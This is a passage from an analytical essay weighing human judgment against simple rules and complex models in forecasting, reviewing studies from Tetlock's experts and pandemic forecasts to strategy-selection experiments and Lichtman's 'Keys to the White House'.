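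Over the whole period, the team was closer in 18 of 33 national forecasts, barely better than chance, though its average error was somewhat smaller. It was also closer in 174 of 297 forecasts for the nine Austrian states, or 59 percent. These results warrant some caution because the team calculated them itself while its minister was defending it, but the national list is complete enough for anyone to recount.

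Even a clear win for the trend rule would have been weak evidence about human judgment, because the contest was closer to *R* against *C* than to *R* against *H*. The rule competed with several epidemiological models run by the Austrian experts, one of which simulated the behaviour of individual people.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' own judgment in the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 forecasts from them over roughly two decades. He typically asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's growth staying about the same, speeding up or slowing down. The period included the end of the Cold War, so the experts had to make forecasts while conditions were changing substantially.

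Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. One gave all three outcomes the same probability. Others used the past frequency of each outcome or predicted that the recent trend would continue. The experts did little better than the equal-probability rule, and Tetlock found no area in which they clearly beat crude extrapolation. Formal statistical models of each time series did better than both the experts and crude extrapolation.

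This order is awkward for Gigerenzer's argument. The experts came last, so *H* ≤ *R* did not hold, and the more complex mechanical method beat the simple one. The result fits the research on clinicians and judges and extends it to a field where the future often doesn't resemble the past. But it concerns the typical expert. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

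### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) ran a similar test during a large and sudden change. It gave teams of social scientists monthly US data on 12 subjects, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months for whichever subjects they chose. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the six months up to April 2021.

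To compare subjects measured on different scales, the organisers used the mean absolute scaled error:

average of |*o*ₜ − *p*ₜ| over the forecast months / average of |*o*ₜ − *o*ₜ₋₁| over the past months

The denominator is the average error the recency heuristic would have made on the past data when forecasting one month ahead. If support for a party used to change by 1 point a month and a team's forecasts missed by 3 points on average, the team scores 3. Scores above 1 are unsurprising here, because the first round's denominator comes from data from before the pandemic and the teams had to forecast up to a year ahead.

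A better test compares the teams with three simple methods given the same task: the average of past values, a random walk (the latest value plus changes like those in the past), and a straight line fitted to past data. The organisers ran each method 10,000 times on randomly drawn parts of the data, to imitate somebody who uses past data without much thought.

| | May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
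| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Months of past data | 39 | 45 |
| Subjects on which teams were significantly better than all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Subjects on which teams were significantly better than the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

In May, the teams clearly beat the simple methods only on people's openly stated views about women and careers, where the simple methods' errors were 1.5 to 1.6 times as large as the teams'. In November, the teams did better on four measures of racial bias and one of gender bias, in some cases with less than half the error of a simple method. But on political polarisation their error was about twice that of the straight line. Even among the top five forecasts for each subject, the straight line had a smaller error about half of the time.

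In the May round, the teams did worst right after the change. Their average score was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, even though forecasting further ahead is normally harder. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that the teams had anchored their forecasts on the latest figures before a period of unusual shifts, after which many of the series began to return to their old levels. Their approach resembled the recency heuristic but lacked its main strength, which is starting afresh from each new observation.

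The teams improved once they had seen some pandemic data. For the months from November to April, the scores of teams that entered both rounds improved from 2.54 with their May forecasts to 1.99 with their autumn ones. Teams that joined only in November did as well as those that updated earlier forecasts, so the gain probably came from the new data and not from teams learning about their own mistakes. The simple methods had the same new data in November, yet the teams beat them on more subjects than before. This is some evidence that people can use early information about a changed world better than a crude rule can.

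However, about half of the forecasts relied purely on statistical modelling, and another 7 or 8 percent combined it with theory. The rest, around 40 percent, came from intuition or theory alone, although all the teams had looked at a graph of the past data. Forecasts that used data in a model were more accurate in both rounds, and the others didn't do better on any subject. Among the statistical forecasts, simpler models beat more complex ones, which supports Gigerenzer's first premise. But his conclusion also depends on the intuitive forecasts doing well, and in the May round they weren't significantly better than the guesses of 802 members of the public.

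The social scientists were volunteers with no money at stake, so other people might have done better. The Forecasting Collaborative also thinks the social scientists might do better in more normal times. That may be true, but it doesn't support the argument that people have an advantage when times are not normal.

### One forecaster or the average of many

So far, *H* has been the error of a typical person or team. Some of the best results for people come from crowds, where researchers average many people's forecasts and score the average as a single forecast. The average is often much more accurate than the individual forecasts.

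Suppose that 3.0 percent of doctor visits next week will be for flu, and that five people forecast 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.9 percent. Last week's figure was 2.7, so the recency heuristic forecasts 2.7 and misses by 0.3. Four of the five people miss by more than that, but the average of all five forecasts is 2.9, which misses by only 0.1.

This follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

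squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

In the example, the average squared error is 0.474 and the variance 0.464, which leaves 0.01. The more people disagree for a given level of individual accuracy, the better their average is. But if they all make the same mistake, averaging can't remove it. Let each person's error have variance *s*² and let the errors of any two people correlate at *ρ*. If the errors have no bias, the expected squared error of the average of *N* people is

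*s*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

If the correlation between people's errors is *ρ* = 0.4, the average of 20 people's forecasts has 43 percent of the expected squared error of one person's forecast, and adding more people can't bring it below 40 percent. A sudden change can raise the correlation because it may surprise everyone in the same way. The social scientists who anchored on the last months before the pandemic would have shared much of their error.

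The best evidence for crowds comes from epidemics. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) combined people's forecasts. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a later paper that reviews this research, reports that the combined forecast predicted the 2014/15 and 2015/16 US flu seasons better than computational models did. A comparable approach did worse than the models in the 2014/15 outbreak of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, in the Americas. The crowd may have done better on flu because people had seen many flu seasons and few had seen a chikungunya outbreak, but two diseases are too few to tell whether familiarity explains the difference.

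In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers for forecasts based purely on judgment. The group was small and tended to be overconfident, but its combined forecasts of case numbers were consistently better than those of two epidemiological models. They also beat an ensemble, which combined forecasts from many teams' models. The group did not have this lead on deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may be good at foreseeing trends that are hard to model but struggle to judge exactly how deaths follow from cases. The UK paper also summarises results from McAndrew and colleagues, who found a similar split, with people about level with an ensemble of models on cases and behind it on deaths.

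These results are good evidence for human judgment under uncertainty. Case numbers depended on new variants, government decisions and public fear, all of which people could read about before the effects showed up in the data. The comparison with the ensemble is also fairer than many others, because both sides had the benefit of averaging.

These results show directly that a crowd can beat complex models (*H* < *C* for the crowd). For flu, there is also an indirect argument that a crowd can beat simple rules. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, cite a study of the 2015/16 US flu season in which combinations of models consistently outperformed simple benchmarks. Farrow's crowd beat computational models in the same season. If those models were about as good as the combinations, the crowd would have beaten the simple benchmarks as well. But they may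 have been weaker, in which case we can't infer that the crowd would have beaten the benchmarks. Scoring the crowd and the recency heuristic on the same weeks would settle the question.

Ben Taieb and Taylor similarly object that the contest between the recency heuristic and Google Flu Trends used a single series and only point forecasts. Public health officials also need to know how likely a much worse week is. The recency heuristic gives only one number, while people can be asked for a range. Mückstein reports that the Austrian team's 95 percent ranges for national cases contained the true figure on 97 percent of days in the first months of 2021. A simple rule could add a range based on its past errors, but those may be a poor guide to future errors when conditions are changing.

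A crowd's forecasts also have to be combined, which is a mechanical step. For *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021), Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues had 562 volunteers answer 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. An algorithm combined their forecasts, and the result was more accurate than any individual volunteer's forecasts. The volunteers supplied the knowledge, but one who followed Gigerenzer's advice to solve the problem herself would have done worse than the algorithm.

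The Forecasting Collaborative also calls its public sample a crowd. But its main statistical comparison scores each participant's forecasts separately and then compares the typical errors, so the public's forecasts don't get the full benefit of averaging. The finding that social scientists were no more accurate than the public overall is therefore mostly about individual members of the public.

### Superforecasters

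Some people forecast much better than others. In a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2011, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers named the most accurate 2 percent or so of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". Many of them stayed accurate in later years, so luck alone doesn't explain their results. The questions were about elections, conflicts, exchange rates and similar topics, usually within a year.

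Superforecasters are the best evidence that people can forecast politics, despite the poor record of Tetlock's earlier experts. But they are not typical people, and they don't usually work unaided. They look up how often similar events have happened, follow the news, revise their forecasts often and in many cases discuss them in teams. Starting from a past frequency is itself a simple rule. If a superforecaster then improves on that figure by adjusting it, the improvement is her own contribution, and a test of *H* ≤ *R* would have to isolate it.

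The best forecasters also have to be chosen on old results and scored on new ones. In the social scientists' contest, teams that were more accurate in the May round also tended to be more accurate in the November round on 11 of the 12 subjects, but only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second. Ability carried over to some extent, but finishing first also depended a good deal on luck.

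### The same questions for people and language models

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by people and large language models on the same scale. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Others come from regularly updated data and ask, for instance, whether a share price or an economic statistic will be higher on a given date. All the questions are about the future, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as it could in a test that uses old questions.

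ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. It extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. The superforecasters' lead in 2025 therefore doesn't show that they are still ahead of models released since.

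While it lasted, that lead was better evidence for Gigerenzer's conclusion than any contest with a simple rule, because people had competed directly with some of the most complex models in existence, on questions about an uncertain future, and won. But they were a select group, and their score came from the median of their forecasts, so they also had the advantage of being a crowd.

ForecastBench includes several simple baselines, and everyone should beat the one that always predicts 50 percent. If 10 percent of the questions on a topic end in yes, always predicting 10 percent gives a Brier score of 0.09 without any knowledge of the individual questions. If 40 percent end in yes, always predicting 40 percent gives 0.24. Whether a score of 0.08 reflects much skill therefore depends on the questions. Only baselines that use each question's own history, such as how often the statistic in question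 has risen in the past, would test the missing premise.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular tournament called the Metaculus Cup. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants, and in 2026 there were reports that an AI had won a cup. If those reports are right, a machine beat every person who entered, on the same questions about the future. That would count against the idea that AI can't cope outside stable situations.

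A single cup is still a small sample, and luck affects the top ranks most. Forecasters on Metaculus can also often see the community's combined forecast. A system that starts from that number and makes small improvements gets part of its score from other people's work, and so does a human entrant who does the same. Beating people also doesn't show how a simple rule would have done. To find out, someone would have to enter a program that answers every question with the past frequency of similar events, or predicts "no change" for questions about a time series, and score it alongside the people and the language models.

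## Does choosing the right rule take a person?

A program that answers some questions with a past frequency and others with "no change" needs a way to tell which answer suits which question. Choosing the rule or model for a given problem is called rule selection, and it gives defenders of human judgment their best way to repair Gigerenzer's argument. They can grant that a computer runs the recency heuristic as well as anyone, and that people who rely on unaided judgment often do worse than a rule, but still argue that a person contributes by knowing when to use which rule.

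Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe ecological rationality as "the meta-level of choosing the right model for a given situation". The choice matters because a rule that works in one domain may fail in another, as Todd notes in *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines*, the introduction to a 1999 journal issue. In Katsikopoulos and colleagues' flu data, recency beat Google's program but the equally simple seasonal rule lost to it, so a forecaster couldn't have chosen between the two rules by simplicity alone.

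The repair works only if people choose rules well, and better than a machine could. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people choose rules, mostly with games about buying shares.

### How people learn which rule pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn to choose strategies from experience. In their theory, a person has a score *q* for each strategy she knows, and she uses strategy *i* with probability

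*qᵢ* / (sum of the scores of all her strategies)

After each decision, a person adds the payoff to the score of the strategy she used. Her starting scores reflect what worked in similar situations before. In four experiments, people's choices improved substantially with feedback, and after enough practice, the strategy that performed best in an environment also best predicted what they chose there.

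Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, applied the theory to the experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which people bought cues about companies. Each of the 24 participants made 180 choices between two shares. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of the six cues cost 1 penny. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1 penny, while guessing without cues earned 3.5 pence on average. An extra cue was worth its price only if it raised the chance of a correct choice by more than about 14 percentage points. The best cue had a validity of 0.90, so once it favored one share, another cue could raise that chance by at most 10 points and wasn't worth buying.

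Participants didn't know the validities at first, but they knew the prices, so they could have worked out that buying a lot of information was a bad idea. Yet Rieskamp estimates that 14 of the 24 initially preferred weighing all the cues to using take-the-best. The average starting scores equalled 10.6 correct answers for weighing and 7.4 for take-the-best. One success with take-the-best would raise its score to 8.4 and the chance of using it from 41 to 44 percent. Newell and his colleagues classed 11 participants as using take-the-best by the last third of the experiment, and 9 as weighing the evidence.

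People did learn, but slowly, and most of the learning came after the experimenters told them the order of the cues' validities, 60 choices in. Someone who forecasts flu once a week would need more than a year to get 60 rounds of feedback. Gigerenzer's claim concerns situations that may never repeat in the same form, where people have little relevant feedback to learn from.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews 11 experimental conditions in which the task was new to the participants. The more take-the-best paid relative to weighing the cues, the more people used it, with a correlation of 0.83 across the conditions. In most conditions the majority used the more profitable strategy, but a sizeable minority never did. The researchers tested 15 personality traits, and none predicted which strategy a person would prefer, so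 an employer would have trouble picking out the good choosers in advance.

Bröder and Newell also mention a different reading of these results. People may gather evidence until they have enough, and adjust how much they consider enough, rather than choose between strategies. Someone with a low threshold would stop after one good cue and appear to be using take-the-best. If this is right, the human skill is more a matter of adjusting a threshold than of choosing a rule. The existing data aren't enough to determine which account is correct.

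### After the environment changes

Gigerenzer's argument depends on people choosing rules well when conditions change. *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies* (Bröder and Schiffer, 2006) tested this by having participants choose among three companies' shares 160 times. Each piece of information they bought reduced their gain by 4 percent. In one environment, relying on a single cue, as take-the-best does, worked best, and in the other, weighing several cues did. After 80 choices, the environment switched for half of the participants within the same game.

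Rieskamp reanalysed the data by classifying each participant as using either take-the-best or one form of weighing. In the first half, 79 percent used take-the-best where it worked better, and 58 percent weighed the cues where that worked better. The table shows the results for the second half.

| Better strategy in the first half | Better strategy in the second half | Participants who used the better strategy in the second half |
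|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing | Weighing | 70% |
| Weighing | Take-the-best | 65% |
| Take-the-best | Weighing | 27% |

A machine that always used take-the-best would have averaged 50 percent across the two changed conditions, because it would have had the better strategy in one and the worse strategy in the other. The people in those conditions averaged 46 percent. Without a change, people averaged 74 percent in the second half. Their advantage over a machine with one fixed strategy therefore disappeared after a change, which is when Gigerenzer expects people to have an advantage.

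The comparison is a little harsh, because it covers all 80 choices after the change, including those people made before they could have learned anything. But in the group that should have started weighing the cues, take-the-best predicted choices much better than weighing did in every block of trials, including the last. It's less clear which habit is harder to break, because when Bröder and Schiffer allowed for more kinds of weighing in their own analysis, the people who had started by weighing were the ones who failed to switch. In both analyses, many people kept their old routine.

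Rieskamp and Otto's theory explains why. A strategy that has worked 80 times has a high score, so a person rarely tries the alternative and rarely finds out that it now works better. With the estimated starting scores, the theory implies that weighing would become the more likely strategy only about 180 choices after the change. People adapted slowly, though faster than that.

Two people may do better than one at choosing the right rule. *The environment matters* compared individuals with pairs and found that both learned to adapt, but pairs adapted faster when take-the-best was the better strategy.

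### Google's engineers and Goldman's economists

These experiments used invented shares and small payoffs, and experts with more at stake might choose better. But when Google's flu program missed the swine flu, its engineers increased the number of search terms from 45 to about 160, according to Gigerenzer's excerpt in Behavioral Scientist (Google never published the exact number). The new version did well at first, but when it began a long run of overestimates, the engineers revised it again instead of simplifying it.

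Katsikopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern at Goldman Sachs. In 2014 the bank's model predicted that Brazil would beat Germany 2–1 on the way to winning the football World Cup, but Germany won that match 7–1 and then the tournament. For 2018, the bank's economists added data on individual players and ran a million simulations. The new model also predicted that Brazil would win, but France did. Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that both groups of modelers were following a heuristic of their own: "When a model fails, make the data bigger and the model more complex".

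The football example is weak evidence of a bad choice, since even a well-chosen favourite usually fails to win a tournament with 32 teams. The flu example is much stronger evidence, because the errors went in the same direction week after week. Gigerenzer presents it as a failure of algorithms, but people with plenty of expertise, money and feedback chose the algorithm, and by his own principle it was a kind that didn't suit the situation.

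Software did part of the choosing by testing 450 million candidate formulas on past data and returning the best one. But it could select only from those candidates, and apparently nobody had included the recency heuristic.

Gigerenzer could answer that the engineers chose badly because they didn't know the stable-world principle. That may be true, and a forecaster who knew it would probably have simplified the program. But the forecaster couldn't have worked out from the principle which simple rule to use. Flu had come every winter in the years the engineers knew about, so the seasonal rule would have looked sensible. Katsikopoulos and colleagues published their comparison after the program had closed, when all the flu figures were available. Someone would have had to pick recency in 2009 to show skill in choosing.

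### Can a machine choose?

The computer scientist John Rice gave the problem its standard form in 1976, in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. He starts with a collection of problems, some measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, and a measure of how well an algorithm does on a problem. A selector *S* is a function that takes the features *f*(*x*) of a problem *x* and returns an algorithm. The task is to find the selector with the best performance

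*p*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)

over the whole collection. For forecasting, the features might include how noisy a series is, how closely neighbouring values resemble each other, and how many past cases there are.

Dawes remarked that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per cue, which suggests a crude rule of using regression if there are at least 20 cases per cue and equal weights otherwise. This rule picks regression for the psychiatric patients in his table (861 patients, 11 cues) and equal weights for the students' grades (90 students, 10 cues), and in both cases the method it picks did better. It also picks regression for the Oregon graduate students (111 students, 3 cues), but equal weights did better there. Two correct choices out of three prove little, except that a computer can apply such advice as easily as a person can.

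Katsikopoulos and colleagues want to map the situations in which simple rules win and those in which complex models do. Their map would be a selector in Rice's sense. This is a problem for the repair, because the better researchers understand which rule suits which situation, the easier it becomes to write that knowledge down and have a machine use it. Choosing the rule would still require a person only where people choose well without being able to explain how and a machine can't learn to do the same from examples.

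Machines can learn from examples which forecasting rules to rely on. Pablo Montero-Manso and his colleagues built a system that uses the features of a time series to weight nine standard forecasting methods, one of which is recency. It came second in the M4 competition, whose contestants forecast 100,000 series. The system did not have to choose a single rule for each series, but it did have to determine which rules should get more weight.

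Researchers have also written programs that model how people choose. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, each strategy has a single score based on its past rewards. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, argue that people choose more flexibly, by learning to predict how well each strategy will perform and picking the one with the best trade-off between its benefits and the time and effort it takes. Suppose a shopper has learned that comparing every feature works well for expensive purchases with few options. She can apply this to her first car even if she has only bought laptops. The model accounts for classic findings on decisions and mental arithmetic, and four new experiments confirmed its predictions. If the model is right, people choose rules with some skill, and a computer can copy their method.

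In *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022), Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained neural networks on many small choice problems and penalised them for complexity, without programming any heuristic into them. Networks given information about the ranking of the cues learned to decide on one good cue, much as take-the-best does. Networks given only the direction of each cue learned to weight the cues equally, as in tallying. Those given neither learned to combine several cues with different weights. In three experiments, people's choices followed the same pattern. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes another automatic method, which finds the strategy with the best balance of payoff and effort for a given environment. It produced both take-the-best and weighing all the cues without either being programmed in, and the researchers tested its predictions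 on more than 2,300 people.

In this research, machines choose between heuristics in much the way Gigerenzer recommends. But the networks were trained on the same general kind of problems they were later given, and choosing the right heuristic is harder when the future is unfamiliar.

### Why the past winner may be the wrong choice

The simplest selector uses whichever rule has had the smallest errors so far. The earlier example of a series whose constant jumps from 1 to 3 shows this selector's weakness. In calm periods, the statistician's model has an expected squared error 0.33 lower than recency's, but from the second period after the jump, the model's error is much higher.

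Suppose the jump comes after 100 calm periods, when the model's total squared error is about 33 lower than recency's. Based on expected errors, a selector that compares totals over the whole record will keep using the model for 11 more periods, until recency has made up the difference. A selector that compares only the last 10 periods will switch after 3. But in calm times, recency will sometimes do better over so few periods by luck, and the shorter-record selector will then use the worse method.

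Choosing a rule is therefore another forecasting problem, because it requires predicting how large each rule's errors will be. A long record is more reliable while conditions stay the same, but a short one adapts faster when they change, so how much of the record to use is yet another choice. Rieskamp sees a similar regress in the older theory that people select a strategy by weighing its costs and benefits, since they would also need a strategy for the weighing.

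People face this difficulty as much as machines do. In Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, the participants who kept using take-the-best after the environment changed behaved like a selector with a long memory, and for the same reason. Neither a person nor a program could have predicted the change from the first 80 choices.

The statistician can avoid choosing between her model and recency by averaging their forecasts. Her expected squared error is then 1.08 in calm times and settles at 2.08 after the jump. She loses very little accuracy while things are stable and avoids most of the damage afterwards, even if she never notices the change. Katsikopoulos and colleagues warn that weights based on past performance may rest on little data, and they doubt that combinations of models can deal with unexpected shocks. The example supports them in part, since recency alone would have ended up at 1.33.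 But it also shows that equal weights can remove much of the need for a good chooser. Todd expects simple heuristics to survive changes in the environment because important cues tend to stay important. When a rule is robust in this way, a person gains less by knowing when to drop it.

People could still have an advantage if they understand why a rule works. For instance, someone who hears that schools will close can drop a trend rule before its errors accumulate. Selectors that learn only from past errors can't do this, but language models might be able to, since they can read the same announcement.

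### Do language models match their reasoning to the situation?

The preprint *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, June 2026) argues that an agent that doesn't know how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few good cues, as take-the-best does, and that longer reasoning should make language models' answers worse in that situation. Bogdan gave seven models 31 questions without a settled answer and 14 controls, such as multiplications and dice problems. The models answered either directly or after reasoning in about three, seven, or fifteen steps, or in as many as they liked. Bogdan ran each combination five times, which produced 7,875 responses.

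On the unsettled questions, the share of correct responses fell from 77 percent when the models answered directly to 62 percent when they reasoned without a limit. On the controls, reasoning changed the share by less than two percentage points. After allowing for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates a drop of 17.3 percentage points on the unsettled questions, with a 95 percent interval from 7.7 to 25.5.

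For the unsettled questions, the study counts only "cannot be determined" as correct. Twenty of these questions were forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 percent of the continent's total by 2030. A model that reasons its way to "no" is marked wrong, even if "no" turns out to be true. A good human forecaster would also answer such a question, by giving a probability. The study therefore measures how often models decline to answer, not whether their forecasts got worse.

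The result also varies a lot between models. Three Qwen models account for most of the effect. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to do worse with more reasoning, but the evidence was inconclusive. One small model did better with more reasoning, and another showed no clear effect. When Bogdan let the effect of reasoning differ from question to question, the probability that it was negative on average fell to 93.5 percent, just under the 95 percent he had required in advance for his main analysis. None of the models was trained specifically to reason at length, and all are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Nobody has replicated the study yet.

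Even if the finding holds up, it is little evidence about whether models can choose the right rule, because the experimenter decided how long they reasoned. The models had no chance to choose a short answer where it was better. Bogdan proposes building systems that estimate how uncertain their evidence is and then decide how long to reason. An experiment on such a system would test rule selection.

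### What would show a human edge

People may have their best chance of beating machines at noticing that a rule has stopped applying. Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, and nobody can list all such events in advance. But people may see exceptions too often. Reversing yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the rule would have been wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. If the rule is normally right 80 percent of the time, a person has to find cases in which it fails more than two and a half times as often as usual. A machine can also detect that a rule has started to fail across all kinds of cases, though only after some errors. In the series with the jump, an alarm that sounds when the model's last four errors average more than 1.5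 in either direction gives a false alarm in about one calm period in 370. It has at least an 84 percent chance of sounding by the fourth period after the jump. Someone who hears about the change could be faster, but only if she acts on the news. Bröder and Schiffer told half of the participants whose environment changed that it had changed, and Bröder and Newell report that this barely helped.

The most direct comparison of human and mechanical choosers favours people slightly. In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (2018), Fotios Petropoulos and his colleagues had almost 700 participants, including professional forecasters, choose models for forecasting time series. A standard algorithm also chose models, based on how well each fitted past data, with a penalty for each parameter the model had to estimate. The models people chose forecast about as well as the algorithm's or better,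 and people avoided the worst model more often. Combining the two sets of choices worked better than either alone. This is evidence that people can add something by choosing the model while a computer does the calculation. But the algorithm was a conventional one that doesn't learn from other series, and the study wasn't designed to test choices after a sudden change.

A test of the repaired argument would extend this design. People and mechanical selectors would get the same list of rules and the same information about each situation, and would commit to a choice before the outcomes were known. A computer would then run every chosen rule, so that only the choices differed. The score could be the share of the possible improvement that a chooser achieves:

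(*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*\*)

Here *E*₀ is the error of the best single rule used everywhere, *E* is the error of the chooser's picks, and *E*\* is the error of a chooser who always picks the right rule. If these are 24, 21 and 18 percent for a human chooser, the person achieves half of the possible improvement. An automatic selector with an error of 22 percent achieves a third, so people would choose better. The comparison should also include averaging all the rules, because that needs no chooser.

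The test would need a lot of situations, many of them drawn from after conditions changed. Someone who picks the better of two rules in 12 out of 20 situations has shown very little, since coin flips would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. With 60 out of 100, that chance falls to about 3 percent. Collecting more cases within each situation doesn't help, because each situation tests only one choice.

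## Does inventing a rule or supplying its inputs take a person?

Someone or something has to invent the rules and supply the facts they use. Green and Mehr invented a short decision tree for heart patients, including where its exits go, and picked its cues from everything a hospital knows about a patient. Then, for every new patient, a doctor had to read the cues, for instance by deciding whether an electrocardiogram showed ST changes. A defender of human judgment could leave all the arithmetic to a computer and still claim that inventing the rule, picking its cues or reading them takes a person.

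### Experts as measuring instruments

The classic evidence on reading cues is the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Einhorn used biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was usually fatal at the time. Three pathologists rated nine features of the tissue on each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had died by the time of the study, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to survival time, and some of the correlations had the wrong sign. But a regression on the ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

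Severity isn't quite the same as time left to live, which may explain part of the poor result. Still, the pathologists had evidently seen something important on the slides but failed to carry it into their overall judgments. The psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's hiring study had the same problem. Einhorn's solution was to have experts measure and a formula combine the measurements. The formula needs the experts here because a regression requires numbers, which the slides don't contain. The linear models in Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) likewise need cues that someone or something has already coded.

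*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* compares the mind to a ruler or a pendulum. It deals with the probabilities of unique events, such as an election result or the outbreak of a war, which have to come from personal judgment. The comparison is helpful because we know how to check an instrument. Suppose two experts' readings of the same cue correlate at *r*, and their errors are random and independent. The average of *k* such experts then has a reliability of

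*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

and the correlation between this average and the outcome is the cue's true correlation times the square root of the reliability. If a tissue feature would correlate with survival at 0.40 when measured perfectly, and *r* is 0.5, one pathologist's readings correlate with survival at 0.28 and the average of three pathologists' readings at 0.35.

A machine that reads slides can take the same test. No machine could read them in 1972, but in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that marks suspicious areas on prostate biopsies for a pathologist to check. Whether a person or a machine is the better reader may therefore differ from cue to cue, and it can change over time.

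### Thirteen questions about a president

Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", the tally of 13 true-or-false answers, is a good case for separating the job of inventing a rule from that of supplying its inputs. Lichtman, a historian, developed it in 1981 with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who had designed methods for predicting earthquakes. They searched the elections from 1860 to 1980 for conditions that went with victory or defeat. Every "true" favours the party in power, and the rule predicts that the party will lose if six or more answers are "false".

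The table gives Lichtman's readings for two elections. The middle column is a rough classification of how much judgment each answer takes.

| Statement about the party in power | Judgment needed? | Clinton, 2016 | Harris, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds more House seats than after the previous midterms | No | False | False |
| No serious contest for its nomination | Some | False | True |
| Its candidate is the sitting president | No | False | False |
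| No significant third party | Some | True | True |
| No recession during the campaign | Some | True | True |
| Growth at least matches the previous two terms | No | True | True |
| It made major changes in national policy | Yes | False | True |
| No sustained social unrest | Yes | True | True |
| No major scandal | Yes | True | True |
| No major failure abroad | Yes | True | False |
| A major success abroad | Yes | False | True |
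| Its candidate is charismatic or a national hero | Yes | False | False |
| The challenger is neither | Yes | True | True |
| **Number false** | | **6** | **4** |

A computer could look up the House seats and count the answers, but charisma is harder to judge. Lichtman has definitions and says he applies them consistently across elections, but The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) lists judgments that are hard to reconcile. Lichtman counted Barack Obama as charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012, and never counted Bill Clinton as charismatic. Even the recession question depends partly on whether voters widely believe there is one. The statistician Nate Silver objected in 2011 that Lichtman could call a candidate charismatic once the candidate was ahead in the polls.

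When the count is close, a single different answer can change the forecast. If a second careful reader had a 10 percent chance of differing from Lichtman on each of the seven questions marked "yes", the two would differ on at least one about half the time (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52). In 2016, changing one "false" to "true" would have switched the forecast from Trump to Clinton.

Two of Lichtman's answers for 2016 changed. Before the election, he counted the third-party question against the Democrats and left the nomination question undecided, although Bernie Sanders had won about 40 percent of the delegate votes. The third-party candidate then got less than 5 percent of the vote, so that answer became "true". The nomination answer became "false", so the number of "false" answers stayed at six.

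### What is Lichtman's record?

Lichtman's 2016 forecast is famous because he predicted a Trump victory when most forecasters expected Clinton to win. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite it as a success of a simple heuristic over big data and polls, and add that the tally of keys had correctly predicted every election since 1984. But Trump lost the popular vote, and as The Postrider points out, Lichtman wrote in an October 2016 paper that the keys predict the national popular vote, not the Electoral College, which decides the presidency. Lichtman has since said that he switched in 2016 to predicting who becomes president because the two results had begun to diverge, and he points to an interview from that September. The Postrider replies that there is no mention of a switch in the interview, and that Lichtman also wrote in his May 2016 book that the keys predict the popular vote.

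The same ambiguity affects 2000, when Lichtman predicted that Al Gore would win. Gore won the popular vote but lost the presidency. PollyVote's *Keys to the White House* points out that Lichtman had therefore predicted nine of ten presidents correctly before 2024. The Washington Times (2024) scores his predictions by the popular vote instead and also finds one miss, in 2016. Lichtman gets all ten right only by using the popular vote for 2000 and the presidency for 2016.

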